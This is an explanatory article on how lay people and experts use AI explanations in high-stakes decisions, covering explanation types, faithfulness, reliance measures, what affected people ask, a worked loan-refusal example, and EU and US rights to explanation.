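# How lay people and experts use explanations of high-stakes AI decisions

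## What is an AI explanation, and what does it mean to rely on AI advice well?

An AI explanation is information that accompanies an AI system's output to show why the system produced it. Doctors, loan officers, recruiters and benefits caseworkers increasingly work with systems that supply both a recommendation and an explanation. In most high-stakes settings a person still makes the final decision, so the explanation should help that person follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The field that builds and tests such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

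Researchers in this field hope that people who see a faulty reason for an AI's conclusion will examine the conclusion more closely and so accept fewer mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) describe this intuition in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and report that most earlier experiments had failed to confirm it. Such results are hard to interpret without knowing what kind of explanation people saw, what they already knew, and how the researchers measured success.

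### Six explanations of one mole

Suppose someone photographs a mole and an AI system returns the verdict "probable melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer. The system and its numbers are invented, but all six ways of explaining the verdict are in common use.

The simplest kind of AI explanation is a confidence score, such as "melanoma, 72%". If the system is well calibrated, about 72 of every 100 moles with this score are melanomas. Designers often offer the score as an explanation, though it is at best a partial one because it shows how sure the system is but not why.

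A heat map overlays the photograph with colour, brightest where the pixels most affected the answer. One way to make it is to cover small patches of the picture in turn and record how far the score falls each time. The map shows which areas mattered, but the reader has to guess which feature in them did. A bright patch at the mole's edge could mean that either the ragged outline or the dark pigment just inside it mattered.

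The system can also show similar moles that it classes as melanoma, and near look-alikes that it classes as harmless. These images can be photographs of real patients or artificial. In *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021) generated artificial examples and counter-examples so that a practitioner could see which traits determined the classification.

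A list of weighted features gives each input a number, such as plus 41 points for a mole's ragged border and plus 21 for its width. Like the heat map, it is a feature attribution, an explanation that shows how much each input, or each region of an image, contributed to the output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, called feature attribution the most common of the explanation techniques that work with any kind of model. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the system's average output over all moles is 10%. With only the border it would output 40%, with only the width 20%, and with both 72%. The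 border adds 30 points if it comes first and 52 if it comes after the width, and SHAP takes the average, 41. The same calculation gives the width 21. The two add up to 62 points, the difference between 10% and 72%.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. One for a mole might read: "If the border had been smooth and the mole under 5 millimetres wide, the system would have classified it as harmless." Usually many different changes would flip the result, and the software shows only one or a few. Such an explanation can also show a refused loan applicant what to do next, but it can't tell a patient how to get better, because changing a mole's appearance would change the system's output without treating a cancer.

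The sixth form is a paragraph written by a language model, such as "The lesion is asymmetrical, has an irregular border and contains several colours, which together raise concern for melanoma." It reads like a note from a colleague. The risk is that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without examining their accuracy or logic, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports from earlier studies.

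All six explanations concern a single mole. Researchers call such explanations local, while global explanations describe how a model behaves across all cases. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 articles. They also distinguish models that are interpretable by construction from those that need a separate explainer. This second distinction matters more for whether anyone should believe an explanation.

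### Explanations made after the prediction

Most explanations are "post hoc", meaning that a separate explainer generates them after the model has produced its answer. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that many current methods are post hoc and that these often fail to produce anything meaningful to non-experts.

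A post hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one, and the approximation may be poor. SHAP estimates what the model would have predicted without a feature by filling in other values, which can produce combinations that never occur in a real patient. A language model can list the textbook signs of melanoma even if the classifier used none of them.

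It is easy to confuse an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did, with its agreement with prior knowledge, which is how well it fits what the reader already believes about the subject. For example, a classifier might learn to associate melanoma with the ruler that doctors sometimes place beside a suspicious mole. A heat map that highlights the ruler would be faithful, even though it looks absurd. A reader who judges explanations by whether they make sense would prefer a paragraph about the mole's ragged borders, which is medically plausible but unfaithful, and would miss the one clue that the system is unsafe.

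A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that an explanation may oversimplify or misrepresent the decision whether the advice is right or wrong, and that either fault can lead people to rely on the system too much or too little.

Some systems avoid part of the problem. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that 116 clinicians tried. It first predicts whether each of several recognised melanoma characteristics is present, then diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names those characteristics in text and outlines the matching regions of the image. Because the diagnosis follows from the list of characteristics, the list accurately explains that last step, but how the network decided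 that a given characteristic was present remains opaque.

### Expert in what?

Studies in this field often sort people into experts and novices, which obscures at least three differences: domain expertise, AI expertise, and experience of the particular task. A domain expert has training in the subject of the decision, as a dermatologist has in skin disease, and a lay user does not. A machine-learning engineer looking at a photographed mole is therefore a lay user, even though they understand heat maps. A family doctor has medical training but may seldom examine a mole under magnification, and a dermatologist who does so daily may never have worked with an AI system's advice.

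*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: formal (theory learned through education), instrumental (skill in applying it) and personal (lived experience). Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. On this scheme, patients have relevant knowledge too. Dermatologists teach the "ABCDE" signs of melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time). A single photograph cannot show evolution, and the patient may be the only person who knows that the mole has doubled in size since spring.

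Lay people may need training to use even criteria described as accessible to them. *SketchXplain* (2026), which explains image classifiers with simple drawings, describes the same five signs as accessible to lay people. But it left out a timed experiment on skin lesions because the concepts are unfamiliar and people would have needed substantial training.

What someone knows is also distinct from their role in the decision. The person using the advice may be a doctor or a loan officer, while the decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as the patient or the applicant. One person can be both, as when people check their own moles with a phone app. Suresh and colleagues note that role-based schemes can group doctors and patients together as "consumers" of a model, although they need different things from it. A doctor has to reconcile the output with clinical expectations and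 justify a recommendation, while a patient has to decide whether to go ahead with the treatment and perhaps explain that choice to relatives.

Domain experts and engineers misunderstand each other in much the same way. According to Paterakis and colleagues, engineers provide a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent, but decision-makers want to know why one variable outranks another, what would happen under a feasible intervention, and whether they can trust the data.

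These distinctions affect how widely a finding applies. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and about half of the studies acknowledged this as a limitation. A crowd worker who guesses whether a defendant will reoffend is a poor substitute for a judge, and not a much better one for the defendant.

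### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) follows earlier work on automation in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Reliance is the person's behavior, that is, whether they follow the advice or override it.

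Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but finds, on reflection, that the advice still looks like the best option available. Someone who generally trusts an adviser may also decide that a particular recommendation is mistaken. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

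In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale correlated only moderately with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the explanations scored higher on the scale, while people who made more use of the underlying evidence scored lower. These correlations do not show whether trust or behaviour came first, but they are reason enough to be wary of any study that infers how people will use a system from whether they say they trust it.

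### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Each kind of error has a rate:

Overreliance rate = wrong AI answers that the person followed ÷ all wrong AI answers

Under-reliance rate = right AI answers that the person rejected ÷ all right AI answers

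In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 80 and wrong in 20. Ana follows 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Ben follows 64 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Because each case has only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong one ends up with the correct one.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong AI answers followed (of 20) | 15 | 4 |
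| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 81 | 80 |
| Overreliance rate | 75% | 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% |

Ana and Ben are almost equally accurate, and neither does noticeably better than someone who accepts every answer unread and scores 80. But they use the AI's advice very differently. Ana accepts 15 of the AI's 20 mistakes, while Ben catches 16 of them but also rejects 16 good answers.

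If the same system moves to a clinic where it is right in only 60 of 100 cases, and both people keep their habits, Ana's accuracy drops to 67% while Ben's stays at 80%. If an upgrade makes it right in 95 cases, Ana reaches about 92% and Ben is still at 80%. Which of them relies on the AI better therefore depends on how accurate it is and on how serious each kind of mistake is, since a missed melanoma does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

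Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging an explanation by accuracy alone, because it may raise accuracy merely by making people accept more advice, whether right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions that the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

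The two rates also have critics. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions. Suppose Carl, who would get 60 of the 100 cases right alone, follows nine-tenths of the AI's right answers and nine-tenths of its wrong ones. He makes 74 correct decisions and 26 mistakes. Accepting bad advice accounts for 18 of the mistakes, which suggests overreliance, but he would have got 80 cases right by accepting everything, so he would have done better to rely on the AI more. Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They would measure separately how much people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Carl's main problem is the second kind of loss,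 because he cannot tell good advice from bad.

Another objection is that a person can give the same wrong answer as the AI without the AI having caused the mistake. If Ana would have given that answer without any help, the AI did not mislead her. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a human-first procedure, in which people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. They count only the cases where that first answer differs from the advice, and measure how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. These measures don't work in an AI-first procedure, where people see the advice from the start, as they do in many real workplaces, because nobody can know what they would have decided alone.

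Published rates also differ in their denominators. The rates above divide by all of the AI's wrong or right answers, while the formulas that Raees and Papangelis list for over- and under-reliance divide by the number of initial disagreements with the AI. The same percentage of overreliance can therefore mean different things in two papers.

### Four biases

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Romeo and Conti distinguish errors of commission, such as removing a harmless mole because the system flagged it, from errors of omission, such as ignoring a suspicious mole because the system raised no alert. Following wrong advice does not by itself prove automation bias, because the person may have had no contrary evidence.

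Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or weigh evidence in ways that support an existing belief. A doctor who suspects melanoma may glance at a heat map, find it convincing and check no further. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a later judgement close to the first answer considered. That answer is the AI's in an AI-first procedure and the person's own initial guess in a human-first one. Schoeffer and colleagues raise the risk of anchoring as an objection to human-first experiments.

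Algorithm aversion means rating or using advice less because it comes from a machine. A dermatologist who overrides the system because the patient's history contradicts its advice is not showing aversion, and may be right. To show aversion, an experiment has to label the same advice as human or machine and find that people accept it more readily with the human label.

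## What do people affected by high-stakes AI decisions want explained?

Doctors and loan officers can follow AI advice or override it, but the people affected by the decision usually can't do either. By the time a jobseeker or loan applicant hears about the system, someone else has acted on its output, and they have to decide whether to accept the result, challenge it or try to do better next time. An explanation that helps a professional catch a mistake may not help with any of these choices.

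People who use AI in everyday life rarely complain about a lack of explanations. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and found that only 1.23% of the risks users reported concerned explainability. Explainability tended to matter to users when the stakes were high and they needed to verify an answer. But these users had chosen their chatbot and could stop using it, unlike people whose benefits or credit depend on an AI system.

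### What people ask when they choose the questions

In most studies the researchers decide what to explain, but in *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let the participants decide. They asked 24 people to imagine a small local referendum on whether to adopt an AI system. Before voting, each person had two 15-minute periods to ask a researcher anything about the system, and the researcher answered aloud from prepared material. In the second period, participants also had a list of questions that an earlier project had collected from AI developers and designers.

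Half of the 24 participants discussed an algorithm built for the Austrian public employment agency. It estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from features such as age, education and nationality, and counsellors would have used the scores when deciding what support to offer. The agency never put it into live use and shelved it in 2021 after privacy objections. The other half discussed a wristband for older people that raises an alarm when the wearer falls and also tracks movement, sleep and eating. All the participants knew little about AI, but nine had relevant professional experience: six job counsellors, two care workers and a doctor. The other 15 were lay people, mostly jobseekers and pensioners.

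They asked nearly 400 questions, which Schmude and colleagues sorted into a catalogue with four categories.

| Category | Questions asked | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System context | 69 | What is the intention of deploying it? Who is responsible? What are the consequences? |
| System usage | 89 | How will it affect relations between people? How does it fit into existing structures? How would it handle this case? |
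| Data | 43 | Where do the training data come from? Are they correct, representative and safe? |
| System specifications | 187 | What features does it consider, and why? What mistakes is it likely to make? |

The figure for context seems to leave out nine questions about whether it is right to use such a system at all. The figure for specifications overstates people's interest in the technology, because many of those questions came up only in the second period, when participants could read them off the developers' list. Most questions about data also came up only then. Without the list, people asked about features, mistakes and limits, but also about things the list did not cover. None of the catalogue's 13 questions about context and usage is on the developers' list.

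Many of these questions were about what would happen around the system. One counsellor wanted to know the options for correcting a result. Another said that some jobseekers open up only in the third or fourth conversation, and needed to know that such conversations would still be possible. A care worker asked how it helped to know that a patient had been at the refrigerator at three o'clock.

### Why people who feel at risk ask about intentions

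According to Schmude and colleagues, people who saw a system as risky wanted to know why it was being introduced, while people who saw little risk asked how it worked. They analysed this difference using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of making sense of a thing. For example, someone can explain why an alarm clock is buzzing by saying that a circuit has closed (the mechanical stance), that the clock is designed to wake people at a set time (the design stance), or that its owner wants enough time before work (the intentional stance).

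Answers about intentions matter most to people who doubt that an institution shares their interests. A jobseeker could learn how the algorithm weighs age and education and still not know whether the agency is trying to help them or to spend less on them. The wristband raised less suspicion because its purpose was obvious and most participants approved of it. They therefore asked practical questions, such as how to charge it and whether they could shower with it. Of the 31 questions about how to operate a system, 30 were about the wristband.

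The evidence that perceived risk caused this difference is weak. The researchers compared two systems, and different people discussed each one, so distrust of the job agency could explain the result just as well. Opinions about the employment algorithm's risks also varied widely from the start. And the people who discussed it did ask how it works. They asked 28 of the 31 questions about which features a system considers.

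Some of those technical questions were really about values. One counsellor asked what the feature "regional labour market" meant. The researcher explained that it showed how many jobs were available but was also a proxy for where the person lived, and the counsellor called that discriminatory. A feature attribution listing "regional labour market" with a number beside it would not have revealed that the feature was a proxy.

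### More confidence, patchy understanding

After asking their questions, nine participants felt more confident about how to vote. But of the 23 people who rated their understanding before and after, only four rated it higher afterwards, while six rated it lower and 13 rated it the same.

These self-ratings are hard to interpret. A lower rating can be a sign of progress. One jobseeker realised they did not understand the algorithm only by talking about it, and a counsellor who was convinced at first came to think the algorithm was not ready and voted no. People often overestimate how well they understand something, so a high rating can mean very little. For example, one pensioner justified their high rating by mentioning late-night television programmes about AI.

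Several participants sensed that they were missing something but could not say what. Schmude and colleagues call these gaps "blind spots". Participants blamed them on weak maths skills, lack of preparation, the pressure of the interview or never having seen the system in use. Answering people's questions can't address a blind spot, because they don't know what to ask. The developers' list helped by raising subjects that participants said they had not considered.

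Others tried to leave it to someone else to understand the system, such as their family, job-centre staff or "digital natives". One person asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Most people rely on advisers in much the same way for medicine and law, and it can work well if the adviser is competent and on their side. But they need some way of knowing whom to trust. A few participants saw no point in understanding the system. One jobseeker thought it served the agency's interests rather than theirs.

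A year earlier, the same research group had studied the employment algorithm in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023). They gave 30 people the same information as text, in conversation or in an interactive form. Every version followed a fictional jobseeker called Hannah, whom the algorithm placed in the middle of three groups. Participants then explained the algorithm in their own words and discussed whether it was fair. Conversation engaged people more and gave the researchers a better view of what participants had understood. Participants could generally discuss fairness afterwards, but those who understood the system better gave more detailed and better-argued views.

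Jobseekers could not judge this algorithm's fairness from its weights alone. They also needed to know what the agency would do with a low score to tell whether it was bad for them. Gender and nationality could lower a person's score, which sounds discriminatory, but a lower score could in theory bring extra help. The agency planned to give less help to people with high scores, and people with low scores were supposed to get more support at a separate facility. Critics argued that the practical effects could still be harmful.

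### When the reasons are already in writing

People can find a decision hard to understand even when none of it is hidden in a computer. In a court judgment, the judge writes out the facts, the evidence, the law and the reasoning, all of which the losing party can read. For *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people in China who had been involved in legal proceedings and had no legal training, and interviewed six of them. Half rated their judgment as difficult to understand (4 or 5 on a five-point scale). Twenty-six had turned to lawyers or knowledgeable acquaintances for help, and 29 said the difficulty had left them anxious, helpless or dissatisfied.

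Chen and colleagues describe four places where understanding broke down:

- Structure: readers could not connect facts, evidence and reasoning that were scattered through the document.
- Interpretation: they knew the outcome but not why the court had reached it. One man wanted to know why his screenshots of money transfers had not been enough, and a general-purpose AI tool gave him definitions of legal terms.
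- Verification: they could not tell whether an AI's account of the judgment was true to the text. One woman wanted every interpretation to point to the exact line.
- Action: they did not know what to do next. The same woman had begun a labour case without a lawyer and had not known how to write the application.

The researchers then built a reading tool with a timeline, a table showing which evidence the court had accepted or rejected, and links from each AI-generated statement to the original passage. Sixteen people tried it and also read a judgment as an ordinary PDF. With the tool, they worked faster, found the task less demanding and felt they understood the decision better, but their comprehension test scores did not reliably differ between the two formats. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result fits the interviews about the employment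 algorithm and the wristband, where some people's confidence also rose without clear evidence that they understood more.

### Information that people can act on

Professionals who use AI also want to know what they can do with an explanation. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer-science teachers. Each worked through a realistic case with a mock-up of an AI system, with doctors choosing a drug dose and teachers placing students in courses. The researchers used their answers to list 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people would take with that information.

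| Information about | Examples | What participants would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The output | Which of the patient's or student's data led to it; what other data would have led to | Compare it with their own knowledge, consult a colleague, change a decision |
| The making of the system | Its accuracy, its creators' assumptions, its data sources | Decide whether to use it, set expectations |
| The people and sources around it | Professional guidelines, the creators' credentials, other users' experience | Check the output, ask for more information, share their reasons with others |
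| Accountability | How to report an error; consequences for the user and for patients or students | Get help, prevent harm, talk to patients and families |

Participants most often mentioned information from sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines and state teaching standards. Technical measures meant less to some of them. One teacher supposed that 95% accuracy was good, but asked what happened to the other 5% and whether those people would know how to correct a mistake. Participants also wanted to know how quickly someone would respond to a problem. A doctor suggested 20 minutes for a medical question, and a teacher said they would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct.

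Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 mental actions, such as comparing options or revising a belief, 270 actions in the outside world, and 200 with the system. Mental actions were the majority partly because the researchers asked people to think aloud about a mock-up that did not respond to clicks. The study shows what doctors and teachers believe they would do, and it did not include the patients and students their decisions affect.

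Technical explanations provide only a small part of what all these people asked for. A feature attribution answers only the first half of one of the 26 questions in the novice catalogue, "What features does the system consider and why?" It shows which features counted but not why the designers chose them. A confidence score gives some indication of reliability. Neither covers who is responsible, what the result will lead to, or how to get a mistake corrected.

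### One refused loan, three answers

Suppose Nadia applies for a loan and the lender's AI system turns her down. The system in this example is simpler than a real one. It starts every applicant at 33 points, adds one point for each 1,000 of yearly income and one for each full year in the current job, and subtracts one point for each 1,000 of existing debt and six for each missed payment on record. The lender approves anyone with at least 50 points.

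Nadia earns 27,000, owes 9,000, has been in her job for two years and has one missed payment on record. Her score is 33 + 27 + 2 − 9 − 6 = 47. She has never missed a payment, but the credit bureau confused her with someone who has a similar name.

The lender could first send Nadia a feature attribution. For a simple sum like this one, SHAP subtracts the average applicant's value for each feature from Nadia's and multiplies the difference by the points assigned to that feature.

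| Feature | Nadia | Average applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 27,000 | 32,000 | −5 |
| Debt | 9,000 | 6,000 | −3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Years in job | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The average applicant scores 58, and the four effects account for the 11-point gap between that score and Nadia's. The list shows her what counted against her, and if she reads as far as the third line, she may notice the mistake. But it doesn't show how close she came to approval, and its numbers are easy to misread. The missed payment is listed as minus 3, but deleting it would add 6 points to her score. This is because each effect is measured against the average applicant, who has half a missed payment.

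The lender could instead send a counterfactual explanation: "With 3,000 more in income, you would have been approved." Nadia can then ask for more hours or a raise and apply again, or decide that the loan is out of reach and stop paying application fees.

Software has to choose this one sentence from many that are equally true. Nadia would also have reached 50 points with 3,000 less debt. Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out an influential method that Wachter and colleagues published in 2017. It searches for a changed application x′ that keeps this quantity as small as possible:

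λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the system's output for the changed application, y′ is the desired output (50 points for Nadia), and λ sets how heavily a gap between the two counts. The last term, d(x, x′), measures how far the changed application is from the real one. It divides each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants, then adds up the results. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 and debts by 2,000, a rise of 3,000 in income counts as 0.3 and a cut of 3,000 in debt counts as 1.5. The software would therefore recommend that Nadia earn more, even if she could pay off the debt from her savings.

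An applicant can also follow a counterfactual and still be refused. Suppose Nadia finds a new job that pays 3,000 more. She loses her two points for years in the job, so her score rises only to 48 and the lender refuses her again. The explanation was accurate about the system, but it held only if everything else stayed the same. The lender would also refuse her if it raised its threshold to 52 while she was looking for work. A counterfactual describes only the decision already made, but an applicant could easily read it as a promise about the next one.

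Attempts to make counterfactuals more useful can also hide the reasons for a decision. Hashemi and colleagues describe later methods that suggest only feasible changes, which rules out suggesting that someone change their race. This filter makes sense for advice about what to do next, but if race did affect the decision, the applicant needs to know that in order to complain. The filter could also hide Nadia's missed payment, since she can't change the past. Hashemi and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 21% of papers on counterfactual methods had tested them with users.

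The lender's third option is to give the grounds for the decision and a way to appeal: "Your score was 47 and we require 50. We used an income of 27,000, debts of 9,000, two years in your current job, and a missed payment in March reported by the credit bureau. If any of this is wrong or you want a member of staff to review the decision, write to this address within 30 days." Nadia can now see that the missed payment isn't hers. Once the bureau removes it, her score rises to 53 and she qualifies without earning more or repaying any debt.

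Nadia's appeal will only delay the outcome if the reviewer has no authority to overrule the score or defers to it out of automation bias. If all her data had been correct, the counterfactual would have helped her more, because she would have had no error to report.

### What the law grants

In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

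The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, yet the information it gave her showed that her credit was very good.

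The Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated credit assessment have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" rules out an explanation that sounds reasonable but misdescribes the system. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

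According to the judgment, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A counterfactual alone would probably not achieve this for Nadia, because it would not show her which data the lender had used.

These rights apply only if the decision is automated. Companies can't avoid them just by having one firm calculate a credit score and another refuse the customer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the second firm "draws strongly" on it. But when a loan officer or caseworker really weighs the AI's advice and makes their own decision, Article 15(1)(h) may not guarantee an explanation.

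Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice. People who are significantly affected by such a decision and believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. AI in medical devices generally falls under a different annex, so a patient could not use Article 86 to ask about a mole classifier.

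It is not clear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's timetable. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. The exceptions do include the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. For systems listed in Annex III, these rules apply only from 2 December 2027, a postponement of 16 months that FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026) also records. Article 86 therefore formally applies already, but it depends on a classification that does not take effect until December 2027, so Nadia would be safer relying on the GDPR.

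American law is older and narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can request those reasons, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so Nadia's letter might just list her income, her debts and a delinquent payment, much like a feature attribution without the numbers.

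A second American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would help her more. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the bureau that supplied it and tell her she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The copy would show her the false missed payment. Neither law gives her a general right to have a person at the lender reconsider the refusal, so she may have to apply again once the bureau has corrected its record.

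## How do lay people and experts judge whether an explanation is good?

Nadia may have a legal right to a clear explanation of her loan refusal, but she still has to judge whether the explanation she gets is good. A doctor who gets a heat map with a diagnosis has to do the same. Both will be tempted to judge the explanation by whether it makes them feel they understand. Psychologists were testing how reliable that feeling is years before heat maps reached clinics.

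### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 items work. For four of the items they then wrote out how the thing works, with each step causing the next. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

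Their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since found it in children and experts. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people.

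People rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it, but the cause is less certain. The usual account is that the attempt exposes gaps in what they know about it. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people who had tried to explain how a zip works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Struggling with one explanation may instead make people more modest about what they know in general.

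Some of the high first ratings may also come from people rating how well they know how to use a thing, rather than how well they understand its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, found that people rated themselves more accurately when told to think about a thing's mechanism instead of its use.

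A person who can read an AI explanation may make a similar mistake and think they understand the model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for medical predictions. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them. For example, one chart showed how important each measurement was to a diabetes model overall, but not whether a higher body mass index raised or lowered the predicted risk. The correct answer to a statement about that was therefore "cannot infer".

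| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Plot of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% |
| Chart of each measurement's importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model's structure | 50% |

People did worse at recognising what an explanation left out. They did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% saw that the explanation did not contain the answer. Those who read too much into an explanation were also more confident than those who noticed that the answer was missing. Some people may have avoided "cannot infer" because they felt that a quiz question needs an answer. Still, the explanations accurately described simple models, so the mistakes came from how people read the explanations.

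*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could also strengthen the illusion of understanding, because people may feel they already know whatever they can easily look up. Training may not remove this illusion. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay people's understanding as coarse and full of gaps, but notes recent views that scientists' understanding may not be so different.

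### Do irrelevant brain scans make an explanation better?

In 2008 Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested whether people notice when an explanation is bad. One of their 18 topics was the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Each explanation also came in a version that mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe but gave no further reason for the finding.

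*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original study of this effect, whose participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts, who liked good explanations less when they contained it.

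The added neuroscience also made the explanations longer. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier findings that people prefer longer explanations, and even ones that only add an empty label. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that length and neuroscience each added to people's satisfaction. According to Väth and colleagues, Bennett and McLaughlin later combined 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found that neuroscience had a mild effect on lay people's ratings.

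That effect concerns words about the brain. A well-known finding is that brain images also make a text more credible, but *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) found little support for it in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also found little support for the idea that brain images have undue influence.

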